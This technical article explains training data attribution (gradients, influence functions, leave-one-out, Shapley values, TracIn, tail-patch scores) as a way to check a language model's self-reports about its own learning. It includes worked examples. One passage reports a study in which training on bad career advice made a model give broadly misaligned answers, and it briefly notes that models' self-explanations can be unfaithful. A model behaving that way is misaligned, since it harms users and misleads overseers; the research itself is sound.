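# Choosing a ground truth for how much a training example teaches a neural network

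## What is being measured, and why a reference is needed

Training data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. Its methods can also help to check a language model's statements about itself. Suppose a tester shows a model a text and asks it to rate, from 1 to 10, how important the text is for its own learning, and the model answers 8. To judge this self-report, the tester needs a reference measure of how much the text teaches that model, obtained without asking the model. Several quantities could serve as this reference, and they do not always rank the same texts highest.

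A plausible explanation still needs to be checked against a reference. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) observe that a model's account of its own decision can sound reasonable and have no relation to the computation behind it, so they graded explanations against outside measurements. For example, to test whether a hint in a multiple-choice prompt mattered to the model's answer, they deleted the hint, ran the model again and checked whether the answer changed. That takes one extra run. The corresponding test for learning is to delete a text from the training data and train again, which for a large language model can cost about as much as building it did.

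The closest precedent for asking a model how useful a text is for training is Ask-LLM, a filter for pretraining data, the text from which a language model first learns. In *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2024) asked a language model whether a passage contained "informative signal" for pretraining and used the probability of the answer "yes" as the score. Models trained only on high-scoring passages did better than models trained on the whole dataset, even when the filter had rejected 90% of it. This shows that the scores were useful for choosing data in bulk, but not that any single score was accurate. The model that scored the passages was also not the one that learned from them. The prompt's criteria also included good formatting, usable knowledge and the absence of harmful content, all of which a reader can judge from the text alone. Sachdeva and colleagues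 meant the question to correct the mistakes of filters that rely on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Such filters can keep a passage that repeats the same words endlessly and reject an informative one on a niche topic.

A self-report test measures something narrower, whether a model's ratings track its own learning. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) judge the evidence so far insufficient to show that language models monitor their own states.

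### Parameters, loss and the update step

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and large language models have billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from the desired output. For a language model, the loss is the negative log probability of the correct text. The loss on a word is about 0.69 if the model gives the correct word a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gives it one in a hundred. A training example is one item of the training data, such as a document, a prompt with its answer, or a labelled image.

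The gradient of an example's loss is the list of its derivatives, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. One update step on an example *z* is

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(z, θ),

where θ stands for the parameters, ∇L for the gradient and η for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of the step. Take a model with a single weight *w* = 0, which should output 4 and has the loss ½(4 − *w*)² = 8. The derivative is −4. With a learning rate of 0.1 the step moves *w* to 0.4, and the loss falls to 6.48. Real training usually takes each step on a batch of examples together, so what one example does to the model depends partly on its neighbours in the batch.

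A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one point in training. The same text can have a high loss at an early checkpoint and a low loss at a later one, after the model has trained on the same content in other texts. Any statement about how much a text teaches therefore applies only to a particular checkpoint or a whole run. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs on identical data with different seeds generally end at different parameters, so a run with a text and a run without it will generally differ if their seeds do, even if the text taught nothing.

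The gradient gives the slope at one point but not the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes nearby. When there are many parameters, curvature is described by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. In a direction of high curvature, even a small shift of the parameters greatly raises the loss over the whole training set. One example therefore cannot move the parameters far in that direction, though it can in a flat one.

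### Four candidates for the reference

The tester could take one update step on the text and record how far the loss falls. Computing the gradient norm, the length of the gradient vector, takes less computation and doesn't change the model. Leave-one-out retraining repeats the training without the text and compares the result with the model trained on all the data. An influence function uses the gradient and the curvature to estimate how the trained model would change if the text's weight in the training data changed slightly, then uses that estimate to approximate the effect of removing the text.

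The last of these exists because the third requires retraining the model once for every example scored, which *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) calls infeasible at the scale of large language models. All of these except the gradient norm also require the tester to choose an input, called the query, on which to measure the effect. The query can be the text itself or another input, such as a question that the text helps to answer.

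The four may order the examples differently, so the tester can't simply choose the one that is easiest to compute. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that existing methods for estimating influence often give incompatible rankings of the same dataset's examples for the same model. Researchers commonly attribute this to approximation error. Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that a deeper cause is that the methods estimate different quantities, in which case better approximations would not remove the disagreement.

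Agreement here means that the self-reports and the reference measure put the texts in a similar order. Their values can't be compared directly, because the reference is in units of loss or gradient length and the self-reports are ratings from 1 to 10, but a tester can check whether texts with high ratings also have high reference values. Rank correlation measures this on a scale from −1, for opposite orderings, to 1, for identical ones. Spearman's rho is the correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of text pairs on which the orderings agree minus the share on which they disagree. If the ratings put five texts in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the reference puts them in the order 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the orderings agree on eight of the ten pairs and disagree on two, so tau is 0.6. Spearman's rho for the same orderings is 0.8, so a reported correlation is hard to interpret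 without knowing which statistic was used.

### Who else needs such a measure

People who test self-reports came to this problem late. Sindlinger and colleagues list several uses of attribution, including debugging, curating training data, and crediting and compensating data owners.

Finding wrong labels is an old debugging task. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) points to datasets that are scraped from the web, labelled by rough rules or non-expert workers, and too large to check by hand. Mislabelled examples tend to have a large influence on their own loss, so a high influence score is a reason to check the label. But a large effect need not be useful. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) scores an example by how far its share of an update step moves the parameters towards a target state,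 minus a penalty that grows with the size of that share. This penalty tends to lower the score of a mislabelled example because of the same strong pull that makes it stand out in a search for errors. If a model rated such an example 9, the rating would look right by the first measure but not by the second.

Tracing bad behaviour to its source is a newer use. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model to become harmful across many unrelated topics after further training on one narrow kind of bad material. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 pieces of bad advice about careers, after which about 45% of its answers to general test questions were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the advice in different ways and retrained, twelve times for each choice with different starting weights and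 data orders:

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random selection | about 45% |
| Highest influence scores | about 40% |
| Lowest influence scores | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

In this comparison, ratings from WildGuard, a classifier of harmful content, only weakly predicted how a piece of advice affected the model. The loss and length of an example were not very predictive either. The contrast was less sharp in another part of the study, where Paulo and colleagues trained on small selections of the advice and WildGuard's ratings also picked out the more damaging pieces. And the retraining tests the scores on hundreds of examples at a time, so it only indirectly supports the score of any one example. Still, a model that rated texts by how striking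 they look could give sensible ratings and miss much of what training on them does.

People who choose pretraining data also need to know how a text will affect the model in future training. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that a document's value depends on what the model already knows. A document that helped to form an ability may be redundant once the model has that ability, and one that has contributed little may become useful once the model has the prerequisites. A rights holder who wants payment cares about past contribution, while someone planning the next stage of training cares about future value. The request to rate a text's importance "for your own learning" could mean either, so a tester cannot say what a correct rating would be without first choosing one.

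A single score for a whole text can also combine several effects. Matlin and colleagues discuss an experiment on toxic output in a small language model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model markedly worse at ordinary text. Each document's score combined the effects of toxic passages with those of common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. A rating from 1 to 10 also reduces a text's different effects to one number.

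### A regression with six examples

In a large network, it is hard to tell whether two measures disagree because they measure different things or because one of them is a bad approximation. A model small enough to solve by hand lets us distinguish these causes. The model used here has two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ for an input (*x*₁, *x*₂). The loss on an example is half the squared error. Of the six training examples, four have the input (2, 0) and the targets 2, 2, 2 and 6, and two have the input (0, 1) and the targets 0 and 4. Example A has target 6, and example B has target 4.

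Because every input has a zero in one place, the data determine the two weights separately. The model must give the same prediction, 2*w*₁, for all four examples with input (2, 0), and the squared error is smallest when that prediction equals their average target, 3. Hence *w*₁ = 1.5. The other two examples have an average target of 2 and an input of 1, so *w*₂ = 2. The fit is **w** = (1.5, 2), and it leaves these residuals (target minus prediction):

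| Example | Input | Target | Prediction | Residual | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Three others with A's input, each | (2, 0) | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One other with B's input | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

The model misses A by more than it misses B. The data also cover A's direction better than B's. Four examples bear on *w*₁, the weight for A's direction, each with an input of 2, while only two bear on *w*₂, the weight for B's, each with an input of 1. As a result, the loss curves eight times as strongly along *w*₁ as along *w*₂. The six losses add up to 10 at the fit. Moving *w*₁ by 0.5 raises the total to 12, while moving *w*₂ by the same amount raises it only to 10.25.

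The model has a single best fit that doesn't depend on a random seed, so each of the four measures has an exact value for both examples. The model's error was larger on A than on B, but three other examples also provide information about the weight that A affects, while the training set contains little information about *w*₂ besides B. Which example taught the model more?

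## Defining "teaches" before measuring it

Whether A or B taught the model more depends on what we choose to observe. Without A, the model would predict 2 for the three other examples that share A's input, and fit them exactly. Training on A raises that prediction to 3, which adds 0.5 to the loss on each of the three, while B has no effect on them. A therefore taught more if teaching means changing the model's predictions on these examples, but B taught more if it means improving them, since B's effect is zero and A's is to increase the loss.

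### Three choices that complete the question

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues define influence only relative to three choices. The behaviour *B* is the number that the tester observes, such as the loss on a query or the probability of a particular answer. The intervention *P* changes one example's role in training, for instance by removing it or giving it more weight. The training process *T* turns that change into a new model, perhaps by taking one update step or by training again from the start. The three together form a specification, S = (B, P, T). The influence of example *k* on a query *q* is then

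I_S(q, k) = E[ B(q; θ_k) − B(q; θ_D) ].

θ_D denotes the parameters of the model trained on the dataset D, and θ_k the parameters the process produces after the intervention on example *k*. E denotes the average over any randomness in training or evaluation. In words, the tester measures the behaviour in both models and subtracts.

A positive value means that the intervention raised B, so how to interpret it depends on the intervention. If B is the loss on a query, a rise after removing a text means the text was helping, while a rise after adding a copy means the text does harm.

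Li and colleagues list the specifications of common methods, including leave-one-out retraining and influence functions. Their list also has an entry for gradient similarity, which multiplies the gradient of the query's loss by the gradient of the example's loss. That entry shows where the other two candidates belong:

| Measure | Behaviour B | Intervention P | Training process T |
|---|---|---|---|
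| Change in loss after an update | Loss on the query | Add one occurrence of the example | One update step |
| Gradient norm | The example's own loss | Add one occurrence of the example | One very small update step |
| Influence function | Loss on the query | Raise the example's weight very slightly | Local re-optimization |
| Leave-one-out retraining | Any behaviour of interest | Remove the example | Retraining |

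Gradient similarity estimates how much one small step on the example would change the loss on the query. Taking the step and measuring the change in loss gives the exact value. When the example is its own query, gradient similarity is the dot product of the gradient with itself, which is the squared gradient norm. Ranking examples by gradient norm therefore ranks them by the estimated fall in their own loss.

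Feature similarity, which compares a model's internal representations of the query and the example, fits the framework even though it simulates no training. Li and colleagues show that it equals the exact effect of one step on an artificial objective that raises the model's output on the example whatever its label. A photograph of a cat would therefore get the same score whether it was labeled "cat" or "dog", although the two labels would teach a classifier opposite things.

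If a model produces some of its own training data, as in reinforcement learning, weakening an early example changes the model, which would then gather different data, as Rege (2026) points out in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*. The tester must therefore specify whether the changed model gets the original later data or gathers new data. Rege constructs a case in which a learner repeatedly picks one of two options and receives a reward, and the two procedures give effects of opposite sign.

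### Different questions and wrong answers

Li and colleagues call it specification mismatch when two methods target different quantities, and approximation error when a method targets the right quantity but estimates it inaccurately.

The one-weight model from the first section shows both. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowered its loss of 8 by 1.52. The gradient-based estimate of that fall is the learning rate times the squared gradient, 0.1 × 16 = 1.6. The difference of 0.08 is approximation error, and a smaller step would shrink it. If the tester instead trains the model on the example until it fits, the loss falls by 8. Neither 1.52 nor 8 is an estimate of the other, because 1.52 is the effect of a single step and 8 is the effect of complete training.

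Econometricians distinguish the estimand, the quantity they want to find, from the estimator, the procedure that approximates it. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) adopts these terms.

Suppose two estimators put the same texts in different orders. If they share a specification, at least one of them must be inaccurate, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone. A third estimator that matches one of them wouldn't settle it, since two methods can make the same mistake by using the same approximation. If the specifications differ, both orderings may be correct. Li and colleagues found such cases in a small model where they could calculate the quantities exactly. The only way to find the inaccurate estimator is to compare each with a more exact calculation under its own specification.

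Likewise, self-reports that correctly rate how much each text would improve a model's answers to related questions could still correlate poorly with gradient norms.

### The text itself, a paraphrase, or something unrelated

Training on a text can change a model's predictions of its exact wording, of the same facts in other words, and of sentences about something else. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured the first two separately. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo models from saved checkpoints and inserted passages about invented entities, such as a government of Mars. After each update, they recorded the log probability of a key phrase in three kinds of test sentence: sentences copied from the passage, paraphrases, and sentences that required the model to combine several facts from it.

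The probability rose immediately in all three cases, most for the exact wording and least for the combined facts. When the model was trained on a reworded passage each time instead of identical copies, the gap between exact wording and paraphrase almost disappeared. Measuring a text's effect on the model's loss on that same text therefore partly measures how well the model has memorized the wording.

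Effects on other subjects can be large too. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 1,320 unusual texts, one text per experiment. After training on a text that associated the colour vermilion with joy, a model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, human skin and polluted water. They gave each text two scores based on its keyword, which was "vermilion" in this example. The memorization score is the keyword's probability in the text's own context after training, divided by its probability there before training. The priming score averages the same ratio over other contexts with the same theme.

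Priming was much weaker when the contexts had a different theme, such as jobs for a colour word. It was also largely predictable, since texts tended to cause it when the model had given the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand before training. So a surprising text may well change a model widely, but some of those changes are errors, such as describing polluted water as vermilion. A tester who asks how much a text "matters" must decide whether such errors add to its score or subtract from it. The gradient norm is never negative, so it cannot distinguish errors from improvements.

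### Early or late in training

Lesci and colleagues define memorisation as the difference between a model's log probability for a text and what it would have been if the model had not trained on that text. They estimate this for the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, by comparing texts already used in training with held-out texts at successive checkpoints. The method gives averages for groups of texts that the model trained on at about the same time, not a value for each text.

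Immediately after training on a group, the effect was larger for groups that came early in the run. At the end of the first pass through the data, it was largest for the groups that came last, and many earlier groups had no detectable effect left. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains this. When it is high, each update has a strong effect, but later updates soon overwrite it. An early group can therefore rank above a late one if the tester measures right after each update, but below it if the tester measures at the end. However, Biderman and colleagues had earlier found no effect of a text's position on memorisation in Pythia. Lesci and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to different metrics and statistical methods.

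The direction of an effect can change as well. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to list the features of animals and plants. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, the example "dog" helped it with "sparrow", since both are animals. Later, while it was learning to tell mammals from birds, "dog" made it worse at "sparrow". Retraining without "dog" and tracking the losses over time gave a similar pattern. If a tester adds up an example's effects over the whole run, the help and the harm can cancel, and an example that mattered at two stages may score near zero.

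### The first copy or the hundredth

Web data often contains the same fact many times. Chang and colleagues showed a model the same invented passage ten times, 100 training steps apart. The gain in probability was largest at the first exposure and then stayed fairly constant, so by this measure the tenth copy still taught the model something. Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and by the end of the experiment both had raised the probabilities to similar levels.

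Measuring what a document teaches by removing it gives a different answer. If a fact appears in a hundred identical documents, a model trained on ninety-nine of them will probably learn it just as well. Each document then has a leave-one-out influence close to zero, so rating it as unimportant is accurate for a single copy, even if deleting all hundred would remove the fact from the model.

The tester therefore needs to state what they are scoring. Rege argues that in adaptive settings it should be a particular occurrence of an example in training, because the model can be in a different state each time the same content appears. That suits a question about one update, but a question about where the model's knowledge came from requires scoring all copies of the example as a group, perhaps with its paraphrases.

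### One dataset or an average over many

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, give duplicates a share of the credit. Let v(S) be the performance of a model trained on a subset S of the data. Put all examples in a random order, and let S_k be the set of examples that come before example *k*. The Shapley value of *k* is the average over all orders of

v(S_k ∪ {k}) − v(S_k),

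that is, the improvement when *k* joins the examples ahead of it. Suppose one copy is enough to teach a fact, and knowing the fact is worth 1. In any order, only the first of the hundred copies brings an improvement. Each copy is equally likely to come first, so each has a Shapley value of 1/100, compared with a leave-one-out influence of 0.

*Bergson*, by Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), describes a software library for data attribution and presents the Shapley value as the exact solution in principle. Computing the Shapley value requires a training run for every subset of the data, which means 64 runs for the six-example regression and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred examples. The library's practical methods instead estimate the effect of removing each example alone and assume that the effect of removing a group roughly equals the sum of those effects. This assumption fails for the hundred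 copies, because removing any one of them has no effect but removing all of them erases the fact.

Even with unlimited compute, the Shapley value is an exact measure only of an example's average contribution over subsets of the other examples. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) groups it with Banzhaf values, which also average this contribution but give every subset equal weight. Almost all of these subsets already contain a copy of the fact, so each copy's Banzhaf value is practically zero. Both kinds of value also depend on models trained on small fractions of the data, and these models may have little in common with the model that gives the self-report.

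Averaging over training runs raises a similar difficulty. According to *MAGIC* (2025), most attribution methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, not how one particular model would have turned out with different data. *MAGIC* proposes holding the randomness fixed so that only the data varies. An average can also hide an effect. If a text lowers a query's loss by 1 in half of the runs and raises it by 1 in the other half, the influence formula gives zero. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) look for examples that strongly change the spread of results across runs, even if the mean stays the same. A self-report about "your own learning" concerns one model, so a measurement on that model is a more direct reference for it than an average over retrained models.

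### When the scale makes no difference

Li and colleagues prove that two behaviours give identical exact rankings of training examples for any given query if one behaviour is a strictly increasing function of the other and the intervention and training process stay the same. Every example's new model is compared with the same original model, so ranking the examples by change in behaviour is the same as ranking the new models by the behaviour itself. A strictly increasing function preserves that order.

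Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.5. After retraining without text X, the probability is 0.25, and after retraining without text Y, it is 0.4. X matters more whether the tester measures the change in probability or in log probability. Using the loss reverses the signs, but the tester can flip them back. A rank correlation with the self-reports would be the same in each case.

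The proof fixes one query, however, and many tests of self-reports would use each text as its own query. Suppose training raises the probability of one text's key phrase from 0.01 to 0.1 and that of another's from 0.5 to 0.9. The second text taught more if we measure the gain in probability (0.4 against 0.09), but the first taught more if we measure the gain in log probability (2.30 against 0.59). Total loss and average loss per word can also rank texts differently when the texts differ in length.

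The guarantee also fails if the tester ignores the sign and ranks by the size of the change. The proof doesn't cover averages over several runs either, because it assumes a single new model for each example. Li and colleagues add that, with approximate scores, even two behaviours that the proposition treats as equivalent can produce slightly different rankings.

### A form for the tester

A tester can record these choices before collecting any ratings. This form describes a test about learning from one further update:

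| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question to the model | "If you took one training step on this text now, how many times more likely would you become to state its main fact in other words? Answer from 1 (no more likely, or less) to 10 (far more likely)." |
| Behaviour and scale | Log probability of the phrase that completes the fact |
| Query | Five paraphrases of the sentence that states the fact, averaged |
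| Intervention | Add one copy of the text to one batch |
| Training process | One update with a stated optimizer and learning rate |
| Direction | Signed, with all harmful effects counted as no gain |
| Time | At the checkpoint that gives the rating, directly after the update |
| Copies | One copy of a text whose main fact is new to the model |
| Datasets and runs | This checkpoint only, averaged over 20 random choices of the other examples in the batch |
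| Matching reference | Change in loss on the paraphrases after the update |

The wording "how many times more likely" matches the log scale, where equal ratios count as equal gains. To answer "How much did this text teach you?", a tester would intervene by removing the text, then retrain the network. The tester would have to decide whether to remove one copy of the text or all of them.

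## Measuring the change in loss after an update

The simplest way to find out what one update on a text does to a model is to make the update and measure the result. The tester needs the model's parameters and its optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The procedure has five steps:

1. Load a checkpoint, including any state the optimizer has stored, and switch off dropout, the random silencing of parts of the network that some training runs use.
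2. Record the loss on every query.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the training example and take one update step.
4. Record the loss on the same queries again and subtract.
5. Restore the saved parameters and optimizer state before testing the next example.

Without the last step, the scores would depend on test order. If two texts were nearly identical, the second would score lower only because the model had just trained on the first.

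In the regression with six examples, the fitted weights are (1.5, 2). The gradient of A's loss there is (−6, 0), so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves *w*₁ from 1.5 to 2.1. The prediction for A rises from 3 to 4.2, and its loss falls from 4.5 to 1.62. B's gradient is (0, −2), so the same kind of step moves *w*₂ from 2 to 2.2 and lowers B's loss from 2 to 1.62. A's loss falls by 2.88 and B's by 0.38, so by this measure A taught the model more than seven times as much as B.

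The result depends on the query. The step on A also raises the prediction for the three other examples with A's input, whose target is 2, and the loss on each of them rises from 0.5 to 2.42. The total loss over all six examples rises by 2.88.

### The first-order formula

Taking a separate step for each of millions of examples is expensive, so many methods estimate the result from gradients. If the parameters move only a little, the loss on a query *q* changes by roughly its slope times the movement:

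L(q, θ_new) − L(q, θ) ≈ ∇L(q, θ) · (θ_new − θ).

An update on the training example *z* moves the parameters by −η ∇L(z, θ). Substituting this gives

L(q, θ_new) − L(q, θ) ≈ −η ∇L(q, θ) · ∇L(z, θ).

The dot product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. If it is positive, the update lowers the loss on the query, and if it is negative, the update raises it. A's and B's gradients share no parameters, so their dot product is zero and neither example affects the other.

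With each example as its own query, the squared gradient norm is 36 for A and 4 for B, so the formula predicts that the loss falls by 3.6 and 0.4, compared with the measured 2.88 and 0.38. Both predictions are too high because the slope flattens as the model approaches the target. The formula omits a term equal to half the squared learning rate times the squared gradient norm times the curvature of the example's loss along the step, which is 0.72 for A and 0.02 for B. This term grows with the square of the learning rate, while the estimate grows in proportion to the learning rate, so the formula is more accurate for smaller steps.

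In real networks the formula often works well for ordinary training steps. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared predicted and actual changes in loss on 100 test images during the training of a small network that reads handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.978. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) moved language models with 14 million to 472 million parameters in small increments along their next update and recorded the loss on individual tokens (words or pieces of words). Near the update, these losses generally followed straight lines. The correlation between the straight-line estimates and the actual changes was close to 1, but only after the point early in training, between about 4,600 and 6,000 steps, when progress abruptly slowed. Before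 that point the loss curved more sharply.

A harder test of the first-order estimate is to look only at directions of high curvature, where it could in theory be badly wrong. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the change in each example's loss into contributions from such directions. They added a curvature term to account for this possible error, but it made little difference in their measurements.

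All of this evidence comes from parameter changes during normal training. A test that trains on one text alone may take a much larger step.

### Step size and optimizer

Too large a step can reverse the ranking. At a learning rate of 0.25, one step fits A exactly. At 0.5, the prediction for A overshoots the target of 6 and becomes 9, as far above the target as the old prediction was below it. A's loss is therefore unchanged, while B's falls by 1.5. A sensible check is to halve the learning rate and see whether the examples keep their order.

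Very short steps cause a different problem, because computers round numbers. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values near 3 are about 0.016 apart. Rounding can erase a smaller change in a loss near 3, or an update smaller than 0.2% of the parameter's value. The tester should therefore store the parameters and compute the losses in a more precise format.

The formula above also assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It updates the parameter in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second. If the tester loads the parameters but starts Adam with an empty state, both averages come from the current gradient alone. Every parameter with a nonzero gradient then moves by about the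 learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. In the regression, such a step moves *w*₁ and *w*₂ by 0.1 each. A's loss falls by 0.58 and B's by 0.20, so A's drop is about three times B's, compared with more than seven times under plain gradient descent.

Loading the stored optimizer state is closer to real training, but it mixes in the effects of other texts. With the usual setting, the new gradient makes up only a tenth of the running average, and earlier batches supply the rest. AdamW also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, regardless of the text. To remove both effects, the tester can take a second step from the same checkpoint with the text's gradient set to zero and compare the two resulting models. Even then, most of the text's effect will reach the parameters only over the following steps, through the running average. To measure that delayed effect, the tester would need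 to continue both runs for a few more steps on identical data.

### One text or a whole batch

Real training rarely uses an example alone. To measure what an example contributes to a batch, the tester can compare its loss after a step on the full batch with its loss after the same step with its gradient set to zero. In the regression, the gradients of all six examples cancel at the fitted weights, so a step on the full batch leaves the weights unchanged and A's loss stays at 4.5. With A's gradient set to zero, the other examples pull *w*₁ down to 1.4 and A's loss rises to 5.12. A's contribution is therefore a 0.62 reduction in its own loss, even though the full step leaves that loss unchanged. The result varies with the other examples in the batch, so the tester needs to average over several batches.

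Training on the text alone gives a larger and clearer signal, but the learning rate used for batches may not suit a single text. A batch's average gradient is usually shorter than a single text's gradient, because the individual gradients partly cancel. Many training programs also clip gradients, shortening any that exceed a set length. If the limit is 1, clipping shortens the gradients of both A and B to length 1. This removes the difference in their lengths, so the falls in loss are again 0.58 and 0.20.

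Repeating the step on the same text changes the measure further. After ten steps on A alone, at a learning rate of 0.1, A's loss has fallen by almost the full 4.5. Ten steps on B lower B's loss by 1.76 out of 2. With enough repetitions, any example that the model can fit will lose nearly all of its loss, so the ranking by improvement becomes a ranking by starting loss. Starting loss measures how surprising each text was to the model before the updates, and the tester could have computed it without training.

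### Choosing what to test

To distinguish learning from memorized wording, the tester can measure how the same update changes the loss on the original sentences, their paraphrases and their consequences, as in the experiments with invented facts. A drop in loss on paraphrases is better evidence of learning than a drop on the original sentences alone, especially if the loss falls less on unrelated questions with the same answer.

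Averaging the loss over a broad set of queries can hide most of what an update does. Mircea and colleagues found that, once the loss began to fall more slowly, gradients for different tokens increasingly opposed one another, so improving the loss on some tokens worsened it on others. Between each point in training and one twice as far along, about 95% of the total change in per-token losses cancelled out. Training on a single text could likewise change many predictions and leave the average loss almost unchanged.

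Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models*, used ten narrower queries, each a group of held-out passages on related subjects. They grouped these passages using a separate model that scores text similarity. They applied the one-step procedure to 2,000 training passages of 256 tokens each, at three checkpoints of GPT-2 124M, a small language model. For each training passage, they restored the checkpoint, took one step of fixed length with no stored optimizer state, and measured the loss on each group.

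The loss on a group generally fell more when the training passage resembled it, and this effect grew most steeply among the most similar passages. The most similar fifth of passages accounted for about a third of the positive improvement specific to a group. But many passages did harm, and at the last checkpoint the loss fell in only 52.67% of passage-group pairs. When Xu and colleagues used groups of randomly mixed passages instead, the average fall was only about one to two millionths, which is small enough to make the rounding problem serious.

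Xu and colleagues also compared each passage's gradient with the gradient on other texts from the same group. The rank correlation between this alignment and the improvement specific to the group was between 0.35 and 0.41. This was higher than the correlation for similarity of subject, but it doesn't measure how accurate the first-order formula is, because they computed the gradient and the loss on different texts. The result does show that two sets of queries on the same subject can give noticeably different rankings. The fixed step length also limits the conclusions, because it compares the directions in which passages push the model and ignores how hard they push.

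### The tail-patch score

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used a single update to evaluate methods that search training data for influential texts. They call the update a tail-patch because it comes at the tail end of training. They took one training step on one retrieved text, starting from the final checkpoint and keeping all the pretraining settings, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer to a factual prompt. A method's tail-patch score is the average change over the ten texts it ranks highest for each prompt, across 5,415 facts.

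In one test, the candidates were 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia and the model had 8 billion parameters:

| How the sentences were chosen | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | +0.52% |
| BM25, a search method based on shared words | +0.41% |
| Gradient product | +0.35% |
| Gradient product, with gradients scaled to equal length | +0.65% |
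| TrackStar, which adds further corrections | +0.90% |

The sentences that TrackStar retrieved raised the probability more than the sentences that state the fact. The comparison isn't entirely even, because TrackStar's sentences are the ten highest-scoring out of millions, while the labelled sentences are just the ones that contain the fact. But it does show that stating a fact and raising its probability are different properties. For example, when the prompt asked where a man named Alemayehu Shumye had died, TrackStar's top result from a collection of web pages was about a professor also named Alemayehu. The text doesn't say where Shumye died, but it may strengthen a guess based on the name. A model that rated texts by whether they contain the answer would therefore score worse against this reference than the quality of its ratings might suggest.

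Some updates probably make an answer more likely for reasons that have little to do with the question. One retrieved page repeated a notice listing the languages it was available in, including "English", and scored highly for a prompt that the model had wrongly answered with "English". A tester can detect this by checking whether the same update also makes the answer more likely after unrelated prompts.

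The plain gradient product's low score is surprising because, apart from the optimizer, the product is the first-order estimate of the effect that the tail-patch measures. The gap was wider on web pages, where the texts with the highest products raised the answer's probability by 0.04%, against 1.95% when Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues scaled the gradients to equal length. The unscaled product often favoured long, irrelevant pages with large gradients. Even an estimate that is accurate for typical texts can fail here, because picking the top ten out of 365 million also selects the texts whose scores error inflates most. A tester who uses this estimate should confirm its highest scores by taking the actual training steps.

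The tail-patch remains practical for very large models. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) used it on models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, where repeated retraining was infeasible. They separately examined how well it agrees with a score based on retraining. They describe it as a short-horizon effect because it covers one step from the final checkpoint. It gives little information about the text's effect when the model first trained on it.

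### TracIn: adding up the steps of a run

TracIn, which Garima and colleagues introduced, extends the one-step measure to a whole training run. Its ideal form assumes that training uses one example at a time. Each time training uses example *z*, we record how far the loss on the query falls, and the sum of these falls is the influence of *z*. The influences of all the training examples add up to exactly the total fall in the query's loss over the run.

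Batches break this scheme, because there is no obvious way to divide the effect of a joint step among the examples. The first-order formula makes the division possible. A batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, so the estimate separates into one term for each:

TracIn(z, q) = Σ_t (η_t / b) ∇L(q, θ_t) · ∇L(z, θ_t),

where *b* is the number of examples in a batch and the sum covers every step *t* whose batch contained *z*. For the joint step on all six regression examples, with A as the query, A receives 0.6 and each of the three others with its input receives −0.2. The total is zero, which matches the fact that the step leaves A's loss unchanged.

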